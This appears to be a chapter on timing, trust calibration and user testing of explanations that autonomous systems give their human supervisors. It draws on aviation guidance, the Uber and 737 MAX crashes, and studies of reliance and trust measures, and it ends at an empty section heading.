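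Better wording is only one way to gain time. A vibration could help a supervisor whose eyes are on another robot notice the message sooner. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watching for hazards to ground and aerial vehicles rated their own situation awareness higher with touch feedback alone, and their workload no higher. The robot could also send its message earlier. If it detects the trolley from 12 metres away and travels at one metre a second, it can give the supervisor up to 12 more seconds, more than any rewording would save.

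Sometimes a person can't respond in time, however short the explanation is. If a surgical bed will reach the lift in six seconds, the robot is blocking the doors, and the supervisor needs ten seconds to respond, the robot has to clear the doors by itself and explain afterwards.

Air traffic controllers have a similar problem. In *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain. It suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway, and each layer of explanation has a limit on how long it should take to absorb:

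| Layer | Content | Time to absorb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected traffic | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and a brief explanation | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data that led to the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for the debriefing after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

Controllers hover over an aircraft's entry to see the brief explanation and click to see the fuller one. The designers considered several wordings for an aircraft's place in the order and chose "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. This prediction may well be what a controller wants in ten seconds, but it doesn't give the reason for the aircraft's place or show whether the estimate is wrong. The time limits are design targets, and controllers had tried only early prototypes when the paper was published.

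### Before, during or after the action

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes timing something that designers must specify. In Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, EASA (2024) distinguishes what users learn before an operation from what the system explains during it. It calls the first "latent explainability", because people later use their training to interpret what the machine does. Applied to the delivery robot, its advice might look like this:

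| When | Why then | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | The supervisor has time to learn | Training on how the robot mistakes reflections for obstacles |
| Before the action | The action affects other people or could startle them | "Taking lift B in 20 seconds" |
| During the action | The information concerns the longer-term plan | A new arrival time during a detour |
| After the action | There is no time beforehand | The robot stops for a patient, then shows "Stopped for person" |
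| On request | Only some users need the detail | A comparison of the route costs |

Explanations on request keep the screen clear, but they depend on people knowing when to ask. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each mission, with advice from software that was right 80% of the time. In one condition they could ask to see more of the software's calculations, and they asked on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked.

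Students asked for detail more often on missions they considered difficult. Higher stakes made no reliable difference: students asked on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and 37% of the others. Losing a bonus is less serious than a hospital emergency, so real supervisors may respond more to the stakes. But a "why?" button is least likely to help when a wrong decision looks easy, such as when a parked bed looks like a trolley, because supervisors are less likely to press it. It makes sense to show the uncertainty about the obstacle unprompted and keep the route costs behind the button.

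### EASA's objectives for explanations in use

Timing is one of five attributes that EASA proposes for assessing explanations given to pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers. Before applying these attributes, a developer must decide which system outputs need an explanation. EASA's objectives are guidance for future rules, so they are not yet binding.

| Attribute | What the developer should do |
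|---|---|
| Understandability | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously |
| Relevance | Make sure the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction | Fit the amount of detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust, and let users adjust it where the system allows customisation |
| Timeliness | Define when the explanation is available, and let the user ask for more |
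| Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

The relevance objective is the most useful for the delivery robot because it closely matches the supervisor's task of accepting or overriding a decision. The message "Obstacle ahead" would not meet it. EASA lists six kinds of information that could make an explanation relevant, including the system's goal, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. A supervisor with two seconds to read can't use all six, so a team should choose among them.

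Validity, by contrast, gets one sentence, with no suggestion for how to demonstrate it. A developer would need a test like the earlier one, which changed the stated cause and then an unstated one.

It would be safer to base the amount of detail in an explanation on the time available and the consequences of an error than on how much the user trusts the system. EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with less trust may want more. If the display adapts in this way, a supervisor who trusts the robot too much will see less of the information that could correct that excess trust.

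Two further objectives are to give users procedures for responding when the system detects that it is outside its intended operating conditions or that its confidence is too low, and to warn them of unsafe conditions in time to act. If a robot's position estimate is drifting, this warning could matter more than the reason for its latest turn.

Issue 2 covers AI that assists people or works with them as a team. It leaves for later systems that operate independently, with a person overriding them only when necessary. Its example is one person on the ground managing several drones, which is nearly the hospital supervisor's job. EASA (2026) has since extended the guidance to such systems in Proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until August 12. The draft includes operations where the human is remote or absent, and adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

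EASA is also turning the guidance into regulation. In November 2025, it responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the specifications cover explainability and human oversight, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules.

### Whether more information helps

More information could improve a supervisor's awareness or simply add to the reading. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 and found a promising but uneven picture:

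- *Situation awareness:* Nine of the experiments measured it. Some found an improvement and others found no effect.
- *Workload:* Only two found an increase. The rest of those that reported it found no change or a reduction.
- *Response time:* People responded faster to faults in a nuclear plant and to hazards facing drones. In one experiment on plans for several uncrewed vehicles they responded more slowly, and in another there was little difference.

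The effect of extra information seems to depend on its content. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed nuclear operators reported better awareness when the automation told them which equipment had failed and why. Telling them only what had failed made no difference. In another study, a robot explained that it had detected an obstacle on one side and was turning the other way. Adding "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve people's awareness, presumably because they had already guessed the reason.

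Where the information appears may matter too. Skraaning and Jamieson also gave operators separate displays that showed what plant-wide automation was doing. The operators' awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer process deviations. Kong and colleagues describe three layouts, with explanations built into the main interface, shown on a separate one, or available on demand. The nuclear result is a reason to put the robot's message beside the camera picture, but one experiment with one kind of automation can't settle the question.

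Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure awareness. One common method is to pause a simulation and ask participants factual questions about it, while another is to have them rate their own awareness. One experiment used both and found a benefit only on the factual questions. Self-ratings may partly measure confidence. Another limitation is that participants in 12 of the 17 experiments were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

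More recent experiments are somewhat more encouraging about speed. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their results with those of their earlier experiments on the same vehicle task, people with the more detailed display made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload, but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. The benefit may take practice. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the detailed display made no difference to speed among students who used it in the first block of 50 missions, but those who used it in the last block were faster than those with the simpler display.

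These displays may have saved time because they used pictures. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) also found faster decisions and lower workload. They suggest the reason was that they used icons and graphics, where most other studies had used text. They did not compare the two formats, so this remains a guess, but it is consistent with the time budget.

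Other results are less favourable. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people evidently processed the extra information about ships' behaviour but did not become more accurate, possibly because reading it competed with remembering the ships' earlier moves. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, telling people whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not make their decisions more accurate. This is a reason not to put a bare confidence label on the robot's screen. A range such as "1 to 6 min" might work better because the supervisor can compare it with the time a detour would take, but the experiment did not test that.

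*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls the evidence on transparency promising but incomplete. It also points out that a supervisor needs the authority and enough time to intervene before harm occurs, neither of which a display can supply.

### The Uber crash: no time to read

The 2018 Uber crash shows how little time there can be. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres a second) at night when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road pushing a bicycle. The main events were:

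| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 s | The system classifies her as a bicycle. |
| 1.5 s | The classification changes to "other", and the system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | The system again classifies her as a bicycle, now in the car's path, and recognises the danger. It then holds back its response for one second, a delay that Uber had added because of false alarms. |
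| 0.2 s | The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact. An explanation attached to the alert could not have helped, since reading one word takes longer than 0.2 seconds.

An earlier warning might have helped. Suppose that an operator looking at a phone needs two seconds to look up and brake, and that firm braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car then needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its original speed, so the warning would have to come about 3.4 seconds before impact. If the warning came only 2.6 seconds before impact, the car could not stop in time and would still hit Herzberg at about 34 mph if she were in the same place.

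At 3.4 seconds, however, the system had not determined that it was on course to hit anyone. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history and had to predict its path afresh. It therefore could not have given the true reason to brake. It could have reported that it had detected something it could not identify, which corresponds to the uncertainty in the agent-transparency model. But alarms for every such object might be so frequent that the operator would start to ignore them.

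The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity without any message. It found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a phone, and that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators contributed. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which was off while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the collision in 17.

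An explanation could have been more useful to Uber's engineers before the crash. A replay tool that showed why the predicted path kept restarting might have exposed the problem during testing, when nobody had to react within seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: what an explanation module could have changed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

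William Clancey (2019), a computer scientist who had worked at NASA, told the National Academies' panel that adding an explanation module to the aircraft would not have prevented the crashes. He was not dismissing explanation in general, having helped in the 1970s to build explanations into MYCIN, a medical advice program whose developers used them every day to improve its models of disease. He argued that the most serious failures happen during research and development. Adding automation to an existing aircraft can create complex interactions with its crew that appear only in practice, and methods of design, certification and training had not kept up. Engineers therefore need to study the whole system of people and machines, for instance by simulating how pilots, controllers and software interact, and to design any explanation as part of that system.

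In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unintended MCAS movement. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading, which set off several other warnings at the same time in the real accidents. An explanation would have been one more message competing for the crew's attention. An explanation based on the same faulty sensor might also have indicated that the nose was too high, which would have accurately explained why MCAS acted but misled the pilots about the state of the aircraft.

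The best reply is that the crews and mechanics lacked information that could have helped. Indonesia's investigators reported in 2019 that the manuals and training did not cover MCAS, which made it harder for pilots to respond. A mistake in the aircraft's development had also disabled an alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed. The investigators found that this alert could have helped maintenance staff identify the faulty sensor. Those staff worked between flights and had far more time to read than the pilots did. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail surface, and landed safely.

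In the Ethiopian crash, however, knowing what the automation was doing did not give the crew enough time or physical control to recover. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already told airlines how to counter the automatic nose-down movement. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail but then could not adjust the tail by hand. MCAS later pushed the nose down once more.

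Clancey is probably right about a module added to an otherwise unchanged aircraft. The reply shows that better information, given earlier and to more people, might have prevented at least the first crash. When the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in 2020, it required changes both to MCAS and to the information pilots receive. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. The FAA also required a working alert for when the sensors disagree and new pilot training, including time in a simulator.

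## Trust, reliance and calibration

A supervisor can get an accurate, timely explanation and still accept a robot's wrong decisions. To find out whether the explanation helped, a team has to look at which decisions the supervisor accepts and which they override. This is separate from how much the supervisor trusts the robot.

### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

A system's trustworthiness is how well it does what a person needs from it. Trust is the person's attitude that the system will help achieve a goal in an uncertain situation. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. In *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for people who test military systems, Razin and Alexander (2024) point out that trustworthiness depends on the goal, the surroundings and the level of risk. The delivery robot might be trustworthy in an empty corridor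 at night and much less so when afternoon sun reflects off a polished floor.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the standard account of how trust leads to reliance. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it, which may or may not lead to action. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A supervisor who distrusts the robot may accept its decision because three other robots need attention, while one who trusts it may override it out of confidence in their own knowledge of the building. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid that Lee and See cite, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more when people knew the city well.

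People's reports of how much they rely on a system are only a rough guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. A trust questionnaire therefore can't replace a record of supervisors' decisions.

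In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

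Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the real problem is. Suppose 10 of the robot's 1,000 stops are urgent, and an alarm sounds for 9 of those 10 but also for 5% of the other 990. About 50 of its 59 alarms are then false, and a busy supervisor will probably learn to ignore them all. Parasuraman and Riley also called it "abuse" when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will perform afterwards, and Bainbridge made the same complaint.

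### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways in which trust can match or fail to match what a system can do:

| Property | Meaning | A failure with the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The level of trust matches the system's capability | The supervisor expects 95% of decisions to be right when 80% are |
| Resolution | Trust changes by as much as capability does | The robot is right about 95% of trolleys and 60% of beds, but the supervisor expects 80% and 75% |
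| Functional specificity | Trust attaches to particular functions or modes | After one bad detour, the supervisor also doubts the robot's ability to detect people |
| Temporal specificity | Trust follows changes from moment to moment | The supervisor trusts the robot as much in afternoon glare as at night |

Poor calibration is either overtrust, which can lead to misuse, or distrust, which can lead to disuse. A supervisor with poor resolution may trust the system about the right amount overall but still be unable to decide which stop to override.

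People's trust can be quite specific. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. People also kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand, which is a good reason to tell supervisors about the robot's trouble with reflections before their first shift.

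Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes give better results than a more capable one if people can judge more accurately when to rely on it.

### One hundred decisions

An invented example shows why a team can't judge an explanation by how often people accept the system's decisions. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. An override always reverses the outcome, so it turns a wrong decision into a good outcome and a right decision into a bad one. Four groups of supervisors judge the same 100 decisions. The baseline group has no explanations, two groups have different explanations, and the fourth has another display:

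| Group | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Explanation A | 79 | 19 | 98 | 80 |
| Explanation B | 74 | 6 | 80 | 88 |
| Fourth group | 60 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The good outcomes are the right decisions that supervisors accepted plus the wrong ones they overrode. For the baseline group, that is 76 + 6 = 82.

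Explanation A reduces good outcomes by two, to 80, which is what the robot would have achieved with no supervisor. A team that wants people to accept the robot could still count the explanation as a success, because acceptance rises from 90 to 98. Real explanations can also leave errors uncorrected. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

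Supervisors who see explanation B accept fewer decisions overall than the baseline group. They accept two fewer correct decisions but catch 14 of the 20 mistakes, so they achieve six more good outcomes than the baseline group.

The fourth group accepts 80 decisions from a robot that is right 80% of the time. Its average reliance matches the robot's reliability exactly, yet the group overrides 20 right decisions and accepts every wrong one. Explanation B produces the same acceptance rate and 28 more good outcomes. Average trust can therefore match average reliability even when people judge individual cases very badly, and a team that compares only the averages will miss this.

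### Telling good decisions from bad ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that both affect acceptance. One is how well supervisors tell wrong decisions from right ones, and the other is how willing they are to override at all. The measure of the first is called d′ ("d-prime"). Here a hit means overriding a wrong decision, and a false alarm means overriding a right one:

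d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A supervisor who overrides right and wrong decisions equally often has a d′ of 0, and a higher value means better discrimination. For the first three groups:

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
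|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6/20 = 0.30 | 4/80 = 0.05 | −0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.1 |
| Explanation A | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/80 = 0.0125 | −1.64 − (−2.24) ≈ 0.6 |
| Explanation B | 14/20 = 0.70 | 6/80 = 0.075 | 0.52 − (−1.44) ≈ 2.0 |

The fourth group never overrides a wrong decision, so its d′ cannot be calculated directly, because z has no finite value for a rate of 0. A common correction adds half a case to each count and one to each total, which gives the group a d′ of about −1.3. The negative sign means its supervisors override right decisions more often than wrong ones.

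Supervisors in the baseline group need something that helps them distinguish a parked bed from a trolley. If their d′ stays at 1.1, changing how willing they are to override can give them at most about 82 good outcomes, and they already have 82. Telling them to trust the robot either more or less would therefore gain almost nothing.

These figures hold only if the bell-curve model fits and both kinds of mistake matter equally. They also come from very few wrong decisions. In a real test of this size, the difference in d′ between the baseline and explanation B would have a margin of error of about ±1.0, which is larger than the difference itself. A team would therefore need many more than 100 decisions per group.

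Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found the same pattern in real data. They split people's losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculated how well an ideal decision-maker would do if they followed the AI as often as the participants did. Measured against a supervisor who makes no mistakes, the fourth group has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 40 outcomes.

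One of the three experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed used law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed, but found that relying on it too often hurt participants' performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. Separating these two effects requires an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker could do, which is hard to make when every question is different. Guo and colleagues estimated this in two ways and reached the same conclusion.

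### Measuring when people change their minds

Counting accepted and overridden decisions doesn't show whether the system influenced anyone. A supervisor who accepts a mistaken wait may have thought waiting was right before seeing the robot's decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to make a decision, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. They count only cases in which the first decision differed from the advice, using two measures:

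- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's correct advice, out of all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept a correct decision, out of all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the baseline supervisors first see only the camera picture and choose what the robot should do. Those who agree with the robot never change their minds. The 100 decisions might then divide like this:

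| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor agrees from the start | 64 | 10 |
| Supervisor disagrees, then accepts | 12 | 4 |
| Supervisor disagrees, then overrides | 4 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The table also shows that supervisors accepted 14 wrong decisions. In four cases, the robot's decision led a supervisor to abandon a correct judgement. In the other ten, the supervisor had made the same mistake independently. A less persuasive message might help with the four but would do nothing for the ten. Schemmer and colleagues also consider the distinction ethically important.

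Real supervisors, however, often never form a first judgement. The robot decides, a message appears, and a supervisor who was watching another robot has ten seconds to respond. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which asked people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. A hospital could do the same in a mock control room, but asking for a first judgement makes people think about the case. The methods that improved reliance in the review include several that make people think harder, so supervisors might do better in the test than on a normal shift.

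The measures also leave out cases where an explanation helps a person correct a mistake they initially shared with the AI. For example, the robot and the supervisor might both take a parked bed for a trolley. The supervisor then notices the dashed outline, which means the software is unsure, looks again and overrides the robot's decision to wait. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case because the person and the AI agreed at first, and they regard the correction as collaboration rather than reliance, even though the hospital wants explanations to prompt such corrections. Raees and Papangelis describe an older approach, based only on the final decision, that would count this as appropriate reliance. Two teams could therefore judge the same display differently if they used different measures.

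Measuring hits, false alarms and good outcomes is more practical when supervisors never make a first judgement. The team can add Schemmer's measures in a separate test if it needs to know whether the robot is leading people into mistakes or they are making them on their own.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

If the hospital wants good outcomes, it may not need to care about trust at all. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that overall team performance is a better objective than appropriate reliance. In its hypothetical case, two people, Avery and Blake, classify images with the help of an AI and can tell perfectly when the AI is right. Both follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, so their reliance is almost perfect. Yet Avery's team is expected to get 82% of the answers right and Blake's 55%, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't supply the right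 one. The 100-decision example leaves out this problem because every override in it works. In a hospital, a supervisor could correctly reject the robot's mistaken decision to wait and then send it down a corridor that is closed for cleaning.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) similarly judges explanations by how much they can improve decisions, though it disputes the claim in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues also define appropriate reliance by results, requiring the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. In the example with first judgements, the supervisors alone would get 74 decisions right and the robot 80, so the baseline group passes with 82 and explanation A fails with 80.

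Trying to match acceptance rates to the robot's reliability can even do harm. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right, and supervisors who cannot tell right from wrong accept 80 at random. On average, they will accept 64 right decisions and override 4 wrong ones, for 68 good outcomes, whereas accepting everything would give them 80. A defender of calibrated trust could fairly reply that this example confuses trust with reliance. A supervisor who knows that the robot is right 80% of the time, but cannot spot its errors, should accept every decision.

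The best argument for calibration is that a joint score holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose a software update reduces the robot's right decisions from 80 in 100 to 60. If supervisors keep accepting the same shares of right and wrong decisions, good outcomes fall from 80 to about 61 with explanation A, but only from 88 to about 84 with explanation B. The gap between the explanations grows from 8 points to about 23, which would be hard to predict from the original scores alone. Supervisors who adjust their trust to the robot's performance might also notice the change and start checking more often.

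Razin and Alexander describe how the good record of the US Army's Patriot system hid a serious weakness. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had the time and ability to work out that the aircraft were not missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it. Tests before the war had used a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated trajectories, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war.

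The Army should have included friendly aircraft in the outcomes it measured, as someone who favours joint outcomes could argue. But a team can only measure outcomes in the situations it thought to test. Supervisors who accurately understand the system's limits have some protection in situations the team didn't test.

The delivery robot's team should judge whether an explanation is worth using by the outcomes, giving more weight to more serious mistakes. The minimum to beat is the robot's score without a supervisor. Calibration is more useful for finding out why a score is low and whether it will last. The team could check calibration by asking supervisors how often they expect the robot to be right about trolleys, beds and reflections, and comparing their answers with the log.

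### Estimating trust while the system runs

Some researchers want the system itself to detect misplaced trust during use and respond. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a testbed for this and published the results in September 2026. The name stands for Computational Risk-Sensitive biDirectional Trust. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 logged steps. At each step, CRiDiT compared two numbers between 0 and 1:

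1. The machine estimate represents how trustworthy the chatbot is. It started at 0.925, the language model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark. Hidden observers planted flaws or corrections in the answers and rated how serious each was. The software combined these ratings into degrees of belief that the chatbot was trustworthy, untrustworthy or undetermined. The estimate is the belief in "trustworthy" plus half of "undetermined".
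2. The human estimate represents how much the participant trusts the chatbot. It started from a questionnaire. After that, about 85% of the weight went to whether the participant accepted each answer and 15% to the participant's ratings.
3. CRiDiT subtracted the machine estimate from the human one. A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counted as over-trust, and an equally large negative gap as under-trust.

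In one legal session, the participant's estimate started at 0.658 and the machine estimate at 0.925, so CRiDiT reported under-trust before the conversation began. The participant's estimate later rose to 0.876. The software then lowered the machine estimate to 0.492 because of a planted flaw, before the participant had seen the flawed answer. The gap jumped to 0.384, the widest of the session, and counted as over-trust. Once the participant had rated the answer, their estimate fell to 0.650 and the gap narrowed to 0.158.

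Participants often failed to react to planted flaws. In 16 of 25 cases, the human estimate didn't change. Warnings to check the output also had little visible effect. When a warning appeared on its own during over-trust, the estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust, while explanations that added information without correcting the answer narrowed it in only one of four. Much of this apparent advantage comes from how the gap is calculated. A correction raises the machine estimate by design, which narrows the gap even if the participant is no more careful than before. In three of the six cases, the participant's trust also rose.

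Ding and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The observers chose when to intervene, often after trust had already fallen, so the study can't show what caused any change. The researchers picked the formulas' settings by trial and did not validate them. All 15 sessions began in "under-trust" only because of the benchmark score. The gap was large enough to trigger a response in 103 of the 144 steps. The legal tasks, which had the strictest threshold because they were considered riskiest, triggered the fewest responses.

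A more basic problem is that CRiDiT compares two overall levels. A similar monitor for the delivery robot might compare supervisors' acceptance rate with the robot's success rate. Both rates are 80% in the fourth group, so the monitor would report good calibration even though those supervisors had accepted every wrong decision. Ding and colleagues reach the related conclusion that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of two numbers derived from it.

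For the robot, this could mean recording supervisors' decisions separately for trolleys, beds and reflections, and checking later which were right. If the supervisor accepted the wait, the log can show that a porter moved the trolley after 40 seconds, so accepting was correct. If the supervisor overrode the wait and the robot drove away, its log can't show how long the trolley stayed there. The hospital would need a corridor camera or a simulation of the wait to find out.

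## Testing explanations with users

A team can test an explanation by asking supervisors whether they like it, checking what they have understood, or counting how many of the robot's mistakes they catch. An explanation may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The table starts with the measure that is easiest to collect and ends with the one closest to what the hospital wants:

| Measure | Instrument | Example for the delivery robot |
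|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Questionnaire | Supervisors rate whether the message has enough detail |
| Understanding | Prediction of the system's next action | "What will the robot do if the trolley stays there?" |
| Situation awareness | Questions during a pause in a simulation | "Which robot has stopped, and what is blocking it?" |
| Reliance | Overrides of planted errors | How many of ten mistaken waits a supervisor overrides |
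| Joint performance | Results of the person and the system together | How many of 100 decisions end well |

### Satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand a system. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a short questionnaire for people who have just used a system. They rate, for example, whether an explanation seems complete and whether it helps them judge when to trust the system. Independent judges can use a separate checklist to assess an explanation's clarity and precision without involving users.

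There is little evidence that the scale can separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers used it to rate explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were also sparse and partly false, whereas a design team usually has to choose between two reasonable ones.

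People can be equally satisfied with a useful explanation and an empty one. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone saw the best answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also got a real reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another got a placebo explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The third group got no explanation.

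In the unaided test that followed, people who had seen real reasons were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The two groups with explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction with their own questions, one of which was about whether people had enjoyed the agent, so Hoffman's scale might still have detected the difference. People who had seen real reasons clearly did better than those with no explanations on only one of the two performance measures, the bonus they earned for accuracy.

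Satisfaction is worth measuring, since supervisors may stop reading messages that annoy them. But a high satisfaction score is weak evidence that they have learned anything from the messages.

### Trust questionnaires

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire as well. The most common one has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". It comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force.

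The Trust in Automated Systems Survey may never have been tested in its final form. Expert reviewers for a scale database at George Mason University point out that its developers tested single words, while the final questionnaire consists of statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues) found that the survey skews towards positive ratings. Many researchers also reword the statements to suit their study, and few check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

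The original developers treated distrust as the opposite of trust and combined all twelve answers into one score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 1,485 people, who watched videos of a chatbot and an automated car behaving well or badly, and found that a single score fitted their answers poorly. The paper recommends averaging the answers to the seven positive statements into a trust score and the answers to the five negative ones into a distrust score. A supervisor might trust the robot to find its way but distrust its ability to recognise beds, and a single average would hide this.

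*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), an Australian validation study, also found that the statements formed two groups, but it still treats a combined score as usable. It suggests that the split might be a side effect of the negative wording. In practice, a team can avoid the disagreement with no extra work by reporting both scores.

A more serious limit of both studies is that participants watched a video or read a description and never had to rely on the system. In the Australian study, trust scores predicted whether people said they would follow the AI, but the study did not test whether they would actually follow it.

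### Understanding and situation awareness

The team can test supervisors' understanding by playing a recorded delivery, pausing it just before the robot acts and asking what the robot will do. A good score may only mean that the robot is repetitive. If it waits in 70% of the recordings, someone who always answers "wait" scores 70%, so the team should compare supervisors' scores with that figure. A supervisor may also correctly predict that the robot will wait behind a parked bed, but wrongly think that it should.

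Asking people how well they understand the system is a poor substitute for testing them. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

To measure situation awareness, testers can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask factual questions, as in some of the display experiments described earlier. They might ask the robot's supervisor what has stopped, why, and when it will move again. But the questions can change what people do. Supervisors who have been asked once about battery levels will start watching them. They may also fail to remember a number that they could have looked up in a second. Since each pause interrupts the work, the team should time supervisors' decisions in a separate session.

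### Reliance, joint performance and workload

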